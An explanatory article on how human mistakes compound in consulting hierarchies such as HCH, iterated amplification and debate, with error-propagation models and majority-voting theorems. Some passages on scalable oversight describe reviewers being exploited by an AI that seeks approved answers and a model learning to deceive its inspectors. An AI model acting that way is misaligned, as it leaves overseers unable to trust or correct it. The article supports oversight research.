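# How errors spread when people answer questions by consulting other people, and what this means for human judgement in AI oversight

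## Humans consulting humans, and its place in AI oversight

A consulting hierarchy is a group of people in which one person answers a hard question by asking others easier questions, and they may do the same in turn. Hospitals, courts and engineering firms work partly this way. Since about 2016, AI safety researchers have used an idealised version to describe how people might supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge on their own. This version relies on human answers at every level, and people make mistakes, so its usefulness depends on what happens to those mistakes.

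### How a consulting hierarchy works

Suppose a hospital asks a physician whether a trial of a new drug is safe enough to begin. The application is two thousand pages long, and she has one day to review it. She puts three questions to three colleagues: whether the starting dose is low enough, whether the drug could react badly with medicines the volunteers already take, and whether the doctors running the trial would notice harm in time to stop.

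The colleague with the dose question splits it again. One person looks up the highest dose that did no harm in rats and reports 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Another finds that the usual way to convert a rat dose to a human one is to divide by about six. A third reports that trials normally divide by a further ten as a safety margin. The colleague combines these answers and gets a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. The trial would start at 0.4, so the colleague tells the physician that the dose is low enough. She weighs this with the other two answers and gives her advice without ever seeing the rat table. If the person who read the table took the number from the wrong row, everyone who relied on that number could reason correctly and still approve a dangerous dose.

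Each person in this arrangement is a member, and a member who consults nobody is a leaf. The branching number, *b*, is how many people each of the other members consults, and the depth, *d*, is how many levels lie below the top. If the physician's other two colleagues also consult three people each, then *b* is 3, *d* is 2, and the hierarchy has thirteen members, nine of them leaves.

The consulting hierarchy that matters most for AI is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which every member is a copy of one person and the depth has no set limit. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) described it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, an essay first posted in 2016. He imagined a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the same machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and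 so on.

One reader asked what such a hierarchy could achieve with ten levels, or about 1.1 billion copies, if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that the copies could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass references to longer material up and down the hierarchy. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. They disagreed about whether people can divide such work at all. The research organisation Ought has tried to test this with teams of volunteers.

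A hierarchy produces an answer only if the questioning stops somewhere. Another commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that if Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the result is an endless series of Hughs who never do any work. Each member must therefore answer a question alone if it is simple enough, and otherwise ask only questions that are easier than the one received. An earlier essay by Christiano, *Implementing our considered judgment*, illustrates this with chess. To find out whether White can force a win, a person considers each legal move and asks the same kind of question about the position that follows. The questions continue until checkmate, which anyone who knows the rules can recognize. If the answers at the bottom are right, so are the answers one move earlier, and so on back to the opening position.

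Chess also shows how endless questioning can fail to settle an answer. Positions can repeat, so a careless member may ask a question whose answer depends on itself. "White wins" and "White does not win" may then both be consistent with the other answers in the loop.

Let *J* be any rule that assigns an answer to every question, and let *R*[*J*] be the rule describing a person's answers when they can consult *J*. If *J* = *R*[*J*], further consultation leaves the answers unchanged, and HCH is a rule of this kind. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that at least one such rule exists if answers may be partly random, but there may be many. There is only one when every chain of sub-questions ends in questions that a person answers alone, because those answers determine the answers one level up, and so on. Christiano conceded to a commenter that when the chains do not end,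 the person's behaviour no longer determines what HCH is, and somebody has to rule out the bad solutions.

### Why AI researchers use the idea

Developers train an AI system by rewarding or correcting what it does, so they need a way to tell good work from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by who or what could make that judgement. A computer program can score a game of Go. A person can label a photograph, or say whether a car is driving well. But no single person can reliably judge a design for a city's transit system, because it has too many effects to take in and some appear only after years. Christiano and his colleagues called such tasks "beyond human scale". Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gave several reasons why people answer hard questions unreliably, including biased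 reasoning, missing specialist knowledge, and limits on how much one person can work through.

Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. The term originally meant making good use of limited human supervision. By 2022 it also meant "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the later definition but expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the methods below remain research proposals.

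Difficulty still matters, particularly where AI systems do research. One reason, given in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), is that training tends to remove the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

If a person's immediate verdict is not good enough, developers need some other standard. Irving and Askell considered the answer a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time and their biases pointed out to them. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe that answer, and real people may not have a single such answer. HCH replaces this vague idea with a procedure that determines an answer once the person and each copy's thinking time are specified, provided the questioning ends. Christiano wrote that HCH had "plenty of problems" but that he knew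 no better way to say precisely what a person's enlightened judgement is.

Christiano had already described one of the problems in *Implementing our considered judgment*. A four-year-old who could consult any number of copies of herself would still have nothing sensible to say about political economy. He thought there was a good chance that adults are different, because they know to ask questions such as how to approach a problem, but the definition of HCH doesn't guarantee that they are.

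Iterated amplification trains an AI towards HCH without assembling the hierarchy. A person splits a question, copies of the current AI answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. The developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved AI. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that with unlimited data and perfect imitation the process would produce HCH, which he describes as "a massive tree of humans". In the first experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. Their success is evidence that the training can work, but the experiments did not test how well people split questions or how often they err.

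*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a method in which two AI systems argue over a question in short alternating statements and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the drug example, one system might call the trial safe and the other might object to the starting dose. They would then narrow their dispute to a single figure in the rat table, which the judge can read. The full argument for an answer branches much like a consulting hierarchy, but the judge follows only one path through it and trusts the debaters to have focused on each other's weakest point. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as a question for experiment.

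Both methods start from human judgements, and the mathematical work on them has mostly assumed that those judgements are sound. Irving and colleagues say that their model treats judges as "limited but free of error". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that later formal analyses describe a task as a computation that occasionally uses a person's judgement, which they treat as defining what is correct. Leike and colleagues were concerned about errors when they proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, in which earlier AI systems help a person evaluate later ones. Their paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), calls it "an important open question" whether one system's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

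### What to compare the error rate with

People who call a consulting hierarchy reliable or unreliable often don't say what they are comparing it with. Suppose that each person in the drug example makes a mistake of their own one time in a hundred, and that the physician's final answer is wrong one time in ten. Suppose also that she would have been wrong one time in three if she had consulted nobody and read what she could in a day, and that the hospital tolerates a wrong answer at most one time in a thousand.

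The one in ten is the overall error rate, the chance that the answer given at the top is wrong. The one in a hundred is the member error rate, *ε*, the chance that a member answers wrongly even though all the answers they received were right. Comparing the two shows how much errors build up on the way to the top. It does not mean that the physician should have worked alone, because no other member faced her question. The person with the rat table, for example, only had to read one number.

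Whether she should consult anyone depends on the unaided error rate, *u*, which is the chance that one person gets the top question wrong without consulting anyone. On these figures, consultation is well worthwhile because it cuts her errors from one in three to one in ten, even though the hierarchy errs ten times as often as its members do on their own small tasks.

Iterated amplification needs only an improvement of this sort. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of an AI together do 10% better than one copy, the AI can still learn from the group. In one of their puzzles, the AI had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle, and it could halve the number of repetitions by asking a copy of itself to solve the shorter problem. With that help it was slightly less accurate than its helpers were on the shorter problems, because it needed several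 right answers from them, but it was more accurate than a single copy attempting the long problem directly.

The hospital can't judge from this alone whether one wrong answer in ten is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm wrong answers do. In the example, one in ten is a hundred times too many. Some wrong answers also do far more harm than others. Approving a dangerous trial, which injures people, is much worse than turning down a safe one, which delays a drug. Irving and colleagues make a similar distinction for debate. They are content with an honest admission of ignorance, but write that successful lies "could be disastrous".

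All these rates also depend on which questions people ask. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano gave the extreme case of a machine that could answer 99.999% of randomly generated questions correctly and still be useless, because nearly all random questions are meaningless and it might get every real one wrong. His remedy was to train the machine on questions like those it would receive in use. The problem is worse when an AI system searches for answers a reviewer will approve, because the search may lead it to exactly the cases where the reviewer is mistaken. The reviewer's record on ordinary questions is then a poor guide to how accurately they will judge the system's answers.

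### Random errors, systematic errors and deliberate harm

Random errors are mistakes that members make independently of each other. If a tired reader writes down 300 where the table has 30, a second person with the same table would probably read it correctly. Systematic errors are mistakes that most or all members make on the same question. If everyone in the hierarchy falsely believes that rats break down the drug in the same way people do, further opinions will repeat the mistake.

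*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) models a person's answer to a question *x* as a draw from a probability distribution, *H*(*x*), so the same question may get different answers on different occasions. With enough draws, an observer can identify the right answer if it is the most likely one, but if a wrong answer is most likely, more draws only make that answer look better supported. The essay therefore treats resistance to systematic error as a separate requirement.

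HCH is especially prone to systematic errors because its members share the same education and blind spots. A mixed group of people has some protection against such errors, but AI helpers may have less. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that systems with the same training data and learned parameters may produce more closely correlated work than people do. Irving and Askell expect debate to help a judge who abandons a bias once somebody points it out, but to further mislead a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias.

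People can also cause harm by deliberately giving a wrong answer. A member who wanted the dangerous trial to go ahead would misreport the one figure that nobody else was likely to check. Hubinger accepts that people in HCH might follow a harmful policy "accidentally (or purposefully)", and thinks its safety depends heavily on who they are. Christiano and colleagues thought AI helpers had an advantage over people because developers train each copy only to solve the problem in front of it, so conflicting interests and office politics should not arise. Hubinger is less confident in training because a model might learn to deceive the people who examine it. To address this, one of the proposals he reviews has a person inspect each new model with help from an earlier version.

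An answer can also do this kind of damage without anyone intending it. Christiano noted in *Implementing our considered judgment* that someone who searches exhaustively for the best plan may find one that is very persuasive but wrong. He also imagined an answer that causes anyone who reads it to repeat it as their own answer, whatever question they are working on, so that it spreads from person to person like a virus. He thought this unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions directly, and he expected that enough scrutiny would catch any plausible case. But the people doing the scrutiny also make mistakes. Christiano compared their position to computing with unreliable parts, where the critical question is whether a step meant to correct errors introduces more than it removes. His intuition was that careful people could remove more errors than they introduced.

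## How one wrong answer travels up the hierarchy

Christiano hoped that careful people would remove more errors than they introduced. The difficulty of doing so depends on how quickly errors build up when nobody removes them.

### When any mistake ruins the answer

In some tasks one mistake anywhere is enough to spoil the result. If thirteen people share the work of a long calculation, the total is normally right only if all thirteen do their part correctly. Suppose that members make random errors, so each avoids a mistake with probability 1 − *ε*, however the others do. Then *N* members all avoid one with probability (1 − *ε*)^*N*, and the overall error rate is

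1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*

For the thirteen people in the hospital example, with *ε* at 1%, this comes to about 12%. If each member consults three others and there are four levels below the top, the hierarchy has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 members. The top answer is then wrong about 70% of the time if each member errs 1% of the time, and about 11% of the time if each errs 0.1% of the time. For the top answer to be wrong only 1% of the time, each member would have to err no more than about once in 12,000 questions.

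In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves the same rule for stages of work that must all succeed. He also shows that if mistakes are not independent, the overall error rate is at least that of the worst stage and at most the sum of all the stages' rates. For 121 members who each err 0.1% of the time, it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.1%. It would be 0.1% only if everyone erred on the same occasions. Independent mistakes seldom coincide, so they put the rate near the top of the range.

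Few people realise how fast such errors add up. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports that when people hear that 5% of a spreadsheet's formulas are wrong, many put the chance of an error somewhere in the sheet at only 15% or 20%. The chance is 40% with ten formulas and over 99% with a hundred. Spreadsheets are a useful comparison because each formula relies on numbers from other cells, which rely on others in turn. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects the results of intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in use at organisations, which found errors in 94% of them. But both a spreadsheet and a hierarchy can contain an error and still give the right result.

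### When some mistakes do no harm

In the drug example, the rat table shows 30 milligrams per kilogram, which leads to a human limit of 0.5. The planned dose is 0.4. If the reader writes down 300 by mistake, the calculated limit is 5, and the colleague still reports, correctly, that the dose is low enough. If the reader writes down 3, the calculated limit is 0.05, and the colleague wrongly reports that the dose is too high.

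The pass-through rate, *s*, is the chance that one wrong sub-answer makes the answer built on it wrong. A simple model shows what difference it makes. Leaves receive no sub-answers, so they err at rate *ε*. A member higher up is right if they make no mistake of their own and none of their *b* sub-answers spoils the result. If people one level down are wrong at rate *e*, each sub-answer spoils the result with probability *s*·*e*. The member's answer is therefore wrong with probability

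1 − (1 − *ε*)(1 − *s*·*e*)^*b*

Repeating this step for each level gives the overall error rate, and setting *s* to 1 gives the worst case again. While errors are rare, the expression is close to

*ε* + *b*·*s*·*e*

The total error rate at each level is that level's own rate, *ε*, plus *bs* times the total rate one level down. After *d* levels the total is roughly *ε* × (1 + *bs* + (*bs*)² + … + (*bs*)^*d*).

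The effect of adding levels depends mainly on whether *b*·*s* is above or below 1. Going down a level multiplies the number of people who can make a mistake by *b*, but each mistake must then get past one more person to reach the top, which happens with probability *s*. If *b*·*s* is below 1, each level contributes less than the one before, and the error rate at the top approaches *ε*/(1 − *b*·*s*). With *b* = 3 and *s* = 0.2, it never exceeds 2.5*ε*, however deep the hierarchy goes. If *b*·*s* is above 1, each level contributes more than the one before, and the error rate grows until the approximation fails.

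The table shows the overall error rate, calculated from the full formula, when each member consults three people and *ε* is 1%. The threshold is then *s* = 1/3.

| Depth | Members | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 1/3 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 13 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 121 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 19.5% | 70.4% |
| 6 | 1,093 | 2.4% | 6.5% | 47.5% | over 99.9% |

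Making members more careful helps less above the threshold than below it. Above it, with *s* at 0.6, cutting *ε* to a tenth allows only about four more levels before the error rate returns to its earlier value. Below it, the same cut reduces the overall error rate to about a tenth at any depth.

The model leaves a lot out. It gives every member the same *ε*, *b* and *s*, and it treats mistakes as independent. It assumes that each sub-answer goes to only one person, that nobody notices or repairs a mistake, and that two wrong answers never cancel out. It also assumes that a wrong sub-answer is equally likely to do damage whether or not the others are right, though somebody weighing several pieces of evidence may still reach the right answer when one piece is bad but not when three are.

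Nobody seems to have measured *s* for people answering questions in a hierarchy, but two studies come fairly close. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and checked the suspected errors with the people who had built the spreadsheets. They then corrected each confirmed error to see what changed. Of 117 errors, 70 changed a result, a proportion of about 0.6. Only 19, about one in six of all the errors, are known to have changed a result by 10% or more. On these figures, a hierarchy in which each member consults three people would be above the threshold if the top answer had to be exact, and below it if a rough figure would do.

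These proportions are only a guide to *s*. Some of the harmless errors were formulas that pointed to the wrong cell, which happened to contain the right number. The equivalent in a hierarchy would be a right answer reached in the wrong way. Powell and colleagues also suggest that developers may already have fixed many of the errors that mattered, leaving the harmless ones for the auditors to find.

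Medical research offers a second estimate. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, much as a member combines several sub-answers. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 3,902 meta-analyses that included trials later retracted, and recalculated each one without them. The estimated effect changed direction, from benefit to harm or the reverse, in 8.4% of cases. In 16.0%, the result gained or lost statistical significance. This too is an imperfect measure of *s*, because a retracted trial may have reported the right result, and some meta-analyses included more than one retracted trial.

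The retracted trials mattered more where there was less other evidence. The odds of a change in direction were about 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of ten trials as for those of twenty or more. The pass-through rate can therefore fall as the branching number rises. When people average many answers, each one has less influence, so consulting more people doesn't necessarily push *b*·*s* above 1. But if every answer is a necessary step in an argument, *s* stays near 1 and each extra person adds to the risk.

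### When consulting is worth it

Without correction, the overall error rate is higher than *ε* if wrong sub-answers sometimes cause mistakes. The person at the top makes mistakes at rate *ε* even when everything they receive is right, and in this model wrong sub-answers can only add to that. Consulting others is still worthwhile as long as the overall error rate stays below *u*, the rate for a person answering unaided.

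Suppose a person working alone gets a hard question wrong one time in three. If that person heads a hierarchy with *b* = 3, *d* = 4, *ε* = 1% and *s* = 0.2, the error rate drops to 2.3%. If *s* is 0.6, the rate is 19.5%, so consulting still helps even though *b*·*s* is well above the threshold of 1. Above that threshold, a hierarchy gets worse as it gets deeper, but a shallow one can still beat a person working alone. With five levels the error rate is 32%, barely better than working alone, and with six it is 48%.

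However, people add levels to make the questions easier, so *ε* should fall as the hierarchy gets deeper. An extra level is worthwhile only if the easier questions prevent more mistakes than the additional people introduce. Christiano's warning that amplification can make a system more capable but less reliable is about the same trade-off.

Consulting other people can save time but make an answer slightly less reliable. Suppose a bookkeeper adds up thirty receipts and gets the total wrong 2% of the time. To save time, she could give ten receipts to each of three colleagues and add up their subtotals. If mistakes are proportional to the number of receipts, each colleague errs about 0.67% of the time, so the chance that at least one subtotal is wrong is again about 2%. The bookkeeper must then add the subtotals, and if she gets that wrong 0.2% of the time, the overall error rate rises to about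 2.2%.

The two examples differ in how much easier the parts are than the whole. Errors are about a third as likely with ten receipts as with thirty, so splitting thirty receipts into three sets of ten leaves the overall risk about the same. Splitting a hard question may reduce the risk, because few people could judge a two-thousand-page application in a day, but almost anyone can read one number from a table. Consulting other people helps when breaking up a question removes more difficulty than the extra people and the step of combining their answers add.

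How accurate the members must be depends on the pass-through rate. If any one mistake makes the final answer wrong, a hierarchy of 121 members is more accurate than a person who is wrong one time in three only if *ε* is below about 0.33%, or one mistake in 300 questions.

### How often people make mistakes on simple tasks

People can be that accurate when they copy information, but usually not when they have to think. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combines studies published between 1978 and 2008 on how accurately people handle medical data. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) gives a typical error rate for flipping switches, and Panko's 2016 review covers programming and spreadsheets. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested people on short questions that should be easy without specialist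 knowledge, such as how many mugs are in a picture.

| Task | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a value in a database | 0.29% | Garza and colleagues |
| Flipping a switch | about 0.5% | Panko |
| Writing a line of computer code | 1.9% to 3.7% | Panko |
| Filling in a spreadsheet cell | 3.9% | Panko |
| Finding a value in a patient's medical records | 6.57% | Garza and colleagues |
| Answering an easy one-minute question | 9.2% | Kelly and colleagues |

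The last figure comes from 136 questions, each answered by four people with pen and paper but no calculator or internet access. They took a minute on average and gave 50 wrong answers out of 544. A reviewer attributed all 50 to human error rather than to unclear questions. The true error rate for questions like these may be higher, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of the four people got it right. In the larger set they chose from, people were wrong 19.7% of the time, although some of those questions were ambiguous. On the finished test, which also included variants of each question, the five best AI models were wrong 2% to 4% of the time on a single try.

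The error rates for code and spreadsheets are per line or per cell, but a member of a hierarchy usually has several steps to complete: understanding the question, deciding what to ask, and putting the answers together. If a task takes ten steps and a person gets each one wrong 2% of the time, they have an 18% chance of making at least one mistake.

Working conditions also affect how often people make mistakes. Safety engineers in the nuclear, rail and other industries estimate error rates with a method called HEART, which starts from a basic rate for each kind of task and multiplies it for conditions that make mistakes more likely. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) checked these multipliers against later research. At most, being unfamiliar with a task makes an error about 17 times as likely, time pressure about 11 times, distraction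 four times and boredom about 1.4 times. The two largest multipliers are relevant to HCH, where copies of one person answer questions on every subject, each in a fixed amount of time.

According to Panko, novices typically make about twice as many errors as experienced people, and error rates fall little after about six months. Training alone is therefore unlikely to cut *ε* to a tenth.

An *ε* of 0.1% is thus plausible for copying a figure, but several per cent is more realistic for tasks that need some thought. With *ε* at 3%, a hierarchy of 121 members would be wrong about 97% of the time if every mistake made the final answer wrong, and about 7% of the time if *s* were 0.2. For a question that people working alone get wrong one time in three, the hierarchy with the lower *s* would still be a great improvement.

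### When several people rely on the same answer

So far, every question has gone to a different person, but real organisations save effort by reusing answers. In the hospital, the reader might pass the figure from the rat table to three colleagues working on different questions.

Suppose the reader misreads the table 1% of the time, and a wrong figure spoils each colleague's answer with probability 0.2, independently of the others. When all three colleagues ask the same reader, at least one answer is spoiled about 0.5% of the time. When each asks a separate reader, the figure is about 0.6%, because there are three chances to misread the table. Sharing a reader slightly reduces the chance that any answer is spoiled, but it makes it ten thousand times as likely that all three are spoiled together. That still happens only about once in 12,500 times, but a physician who receives three wrong answers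 that support one another has little reason to doubt them.

*How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) studies a more formal kind of reuse. Its procedure puts yes-or-no questions to an AI model or a person one at a time, accepts each answer permanently, and skips any question that earlier answers settle. The paper compares this with asking every question separately, where each wrong answer produces exactly one wrong fact. Its main measure is first-order risk, the part of the expected number of wrong facts that comes from single mistakes. This measure ignores cases with two or more mistakes, which are rare if *ε* is small.

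Reusing answers adds no first-order risk when one fact implies another and the questions come in random order. Suppose a museum is cataloguing the fossil of a shellfish and needs to know whether it is a whale, a mammal or a vertebrate. The right answer is no each time. A mistaken yes to the whale question would make all three facts wrong if that question came first, since whales are mammals and mammals are vertebrates. If either of the other questions comes first, its correct answer rules out a whale, so nobody asks the whale question. The mistake therefore happens one time in three and creates three wrong facts, an average of one, which is the same as without reuse. Gui and Shen prove that this balance holds however many facts a mistake could make wrong, as long as each rule connects only two facts.

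The balance disappears if the order is fixed. A museum that always starts with the whale question will accept every mistaken yes to it, and one that starts with the vertebrate question will accept none. For a fossil that really is a whale, a mistaken no does the most damage when the vertebrate question comes first. People in a consulting hierarchy usually can't randomize the order, because they need the sub-answers before they can draw a conclusion. If they settle the premises first and never ask about the conclusion separately, nothing stops them from accepting a false premise.

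Even a random order does not protect against an error in a premise that many conclusions share. Suppose a laboratory has 100 readings from one instrument and follows the rule that a reading is trustworthy if someone logged it and the instrument was calibrated. In fact, someone logged all 100 but nobody calibrated the instrument, and none of the readings is trustworthy. If the procedure accepts a mistaken yes to the calibration question, it will wrongly conclude that all 100 readings are trustworthy, making 101 wrong facts including the calibration answer itself. It avoids this only if it has already established, for at least one reading, both that someone logged it and that it is untrustworthy, because those two facts together show that the instrument was not calibrated.

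In a random order, the mistake gets through about 9% of the time, so it produces about nine wrong facts on average. For rules with two premises, the average number of wrong facts grows roughly as 0.89 times the square root of the number of conclusions that share the false premise. It grows faster when each rule has more premises, and with three it would be about 19 for the same 100 readings.

The shared premise raises the expected number of wrong facts by only about 4%, from 201*ε* to 209*ε*, because a mistake on any of the laboratory's other 200 questions produces exactly one wrong fact. But nearly all the danger of a large failure comes from the calibration question, so a reviewer with time to check only one answer should check that one. Asking all 201 questions would also expose a calibration mistake if nobody made another, because the answers about the readings would contradict it 100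 times.

Gui and Shen also show that the damage depends on how answers are linked. In their example, a procedure must decide which of 100 records describe the same thing, and all of them do. If it first compares every record with one chosen record, a wrong answer typically separates only one record from the rest. If it compares pairs in random order, it relies on longer chains of earlier answers, and one wrong link can split the records into two large groups. In simulations with 10% of answers wrong, the first method wrongly separated 17.4% of pairs and the second 45.8%.

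They then used real answers from a small AI model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which judged whether pairs of citations referred to the same paper. Comparing the most similar citations first worked best, although the theory suggested that it could do very badly. The model made fewer mistakes on similar pairs, so its errors seldom fell on the links that mattered. When the researchers spread the same number of errors evenly over the pairs, that method lost its advantage. An average error rate alone therefore cannot predict the damage, because it does not show whether people or models err on the answers that others rely on most.

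Mistakes in widely used answers can also outlast their correction. Xu and colleagues found that retracted trials had substantially distorted the conclusions of 68 systematic reviews, which collect and assess the research on a question. Evidence from those reviews had gone into 157 sets of clinical guidelines. When a journal retracts a trial, somebody still has to find and revise everything built on it. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026), only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

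## Asking several people the same question

The simplest protection against a misread table is to have three people read it and accept the figure that at least two of them report. Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, and let each of the three get it wrong with probability *ε*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err, which has probability 3*ε*²(1 − *ε*), or if all three do, which has probability *ε*³. The total is

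3*ε*² − 2*ε*³

When three people answer a yes-or-no question independently and the majority answer is used, an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, and 1% falls to 0.03%, but 40% falls only to 35%. Voting therefore removes a larger share of errors when people are already accurate. It also works better for numerical answers than for yes-or-no questions, because two people who misread a table will rarely write down the same wrong number.

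### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out in 1785 how the size of a group affects the chance that its majority is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version of his theorem, which assumes that voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. With *p* at 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

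When *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right in a larger group. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right 2% of the time. Even a generally reliable person can be right less than half the time on a particular kind of question, such as whether to convict someone when the witnesses seem honest but are lying. Repeating every question therefore makes a hierarchy more accurate only where its members are usually right, and makes it err more consistently where they are usually wrong. The theorem also fails when voters share a mistake, however many voters there are.

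Condorcet's rule counts every vote equally. That suits HCH, where all the members are copies of one person, but in a hospital some people are more accurate than others. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) analyses the best rule for such a group, which Nitzan and Paroush found in 1982. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the vote of a person who is right with probability *p* should have a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of their odds of being right. A specialist who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, and a generalist who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so it takes four generalists to outvote the specialist. With equal votes, a majority of one specialist and two generalists is right 89% of the time, which is worse than asking the specialist alone. To use the weighted rule, somebody has to know how accurate each person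 is. If they must estimate it from past answers, no single rule is best in every case.

### When the person combining the answers also errs

These calculations assume that somebody counts the votes perfectly. In a consulting hierarchy, the person who receives the three answers may misread or misjudge them, then pass the result to someone else who may do the same. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem for computers by asking whether a machine could compute reliably if every part, including the parts meant to correct errors, sometimes failed.

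One of his basic parts takes three yes-or-no inputs and reports the majority, except that with probability *ε* it reports the opposite. A person can do the same job. Suppose each of the three incoming answers is wrong with probability *e*, so that their majority is wrong with probability *M* = 3*e*² − 2*e*³. The person passes on a wrong answer if the majority is wrong and they report it faithfully, or if the majority is right and they slip. The error rate one level up is therefore

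*e*′ = (1 − *ε*)*M* + *ε*(1 − *M*) = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*M*

Now let the hierarchy have many levels, with each person putting the question they received, unchanged, to three others. The result is easier to see in terms of δ = 1 − 2*e*, which is the chance that an answer is right minus the chance that it is wrong. A perfect answer has a δ of 1 and a coin toss has a δ of 0. Substituting this into the equation above gives

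δ′ = (1 − 2*ε*)(3δ − δ³)/2

The error rate stops changing when δ′ equals δ. Dividing by δ and rearranging gives

δ² = 3 − 2/(1 − 2*ε*)

and the error rate settles at (1 − δ)/2. If *ε* is 5%, it settles at 5.9%, however many levels there are. If *ε* is 10%, it settles at 14.6%.

When *ε* is above 1/6, the right-hand side is negative and the equation has no solution. The error rate then climbs towards one half, so after enough levels the answer is no better than a coin toss, which von Neumann called "total irrelevance". With *ε* at 20%, for example, the error rate is 20% at the bottom, then 26%, 30% and 33% on the next three levels. The threshold is 1/6 because, when answers are only slightly better than chance, a vote among three of them multiplies δ by 3/2, and errors in reporting the result multiply it by 1 − 2*ε*. These two effects cancel out when *ε* is 1/6.

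Even when *ε* is far below the threshold, the error rate cannot fall below *ε*, because the last person can turn three right answers into a wrong one. Similarly, a circuit cannot be more reliable than its final component (Sun, 2025, *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*). If the physician at the top errs 1% of the time, asking more colleagues can bring the hospital's error rate close to 1% but not below it. To do better, the hospital needs several physicians to answer the top question independently, and something more reliable than a person, such as a computer program, to count their answers.

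Members of a hierarchy usually have to combine answers to different questions, such as which dose was safe in rats and how to convert it to a human dose. Voting cannot compare these answers, because they are not supposed to agree. Von Neumann's solution was to alternate between voting and combining. Three copies of the machinery produce each answer, one set of parts takes the majority of the three, and another set combines the majority answers. In the worst case, any wrong input makes the combined answer wrong, so combining three inputs roughly triples the error rate, and the voting has to undo this increase each time. His proof that it can do so requires *ε* to be below 0.73%. People make errors less often than that when they enter values in databases or flip switches, but much more often when they fill in spreadsheet cells or search medical records. Von Neumann added that further rounds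 of voting between the combining steps would raise the 0.73% limit, but the limit of 1/6 for three-way votes is firm.

### Larger groups

A vote among more people can tolerate a less reliable person reporting the result. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, proved the exact limit when each part of a circuit has *n* inputs and *n* is odd. Reliable computation is possible if and only if

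*ε* < 1/2 − 2^(*n*−2)/(*n* × *C*)

where *C* is the number of ways to choose (*n* − 1)/2 items from *n* − 1. For *n* = 3, *C* is 2 and the limit is 1/6, a case that Hajek and Weller had proved in 1991. The limit approaches one half as *n* grows.

The table gives this limit for three group sizes, and the error rate that repeated majority votes settle at for three values of *ε*.

| People asked | Limit on *ε* | *ε* = 5% | *ε* = 10% | *ε* = 20% |
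|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 5.9% | 14.6% | 50% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 29.0% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 5.0% | 10.2% | 23.4% |

Asking five people instead of three changes the error rate a lot when they are unreliable, but only a little when they are fairly accurate, because three people already bring it close to its minimum.

Above the limit, the theorem rules out every way of combining *n* yes-or-no answers, not just voting. Its standard for "reliable" is low, since a circuit only has to keep its chance of error below one half by some fixed margin, however complicated the question.

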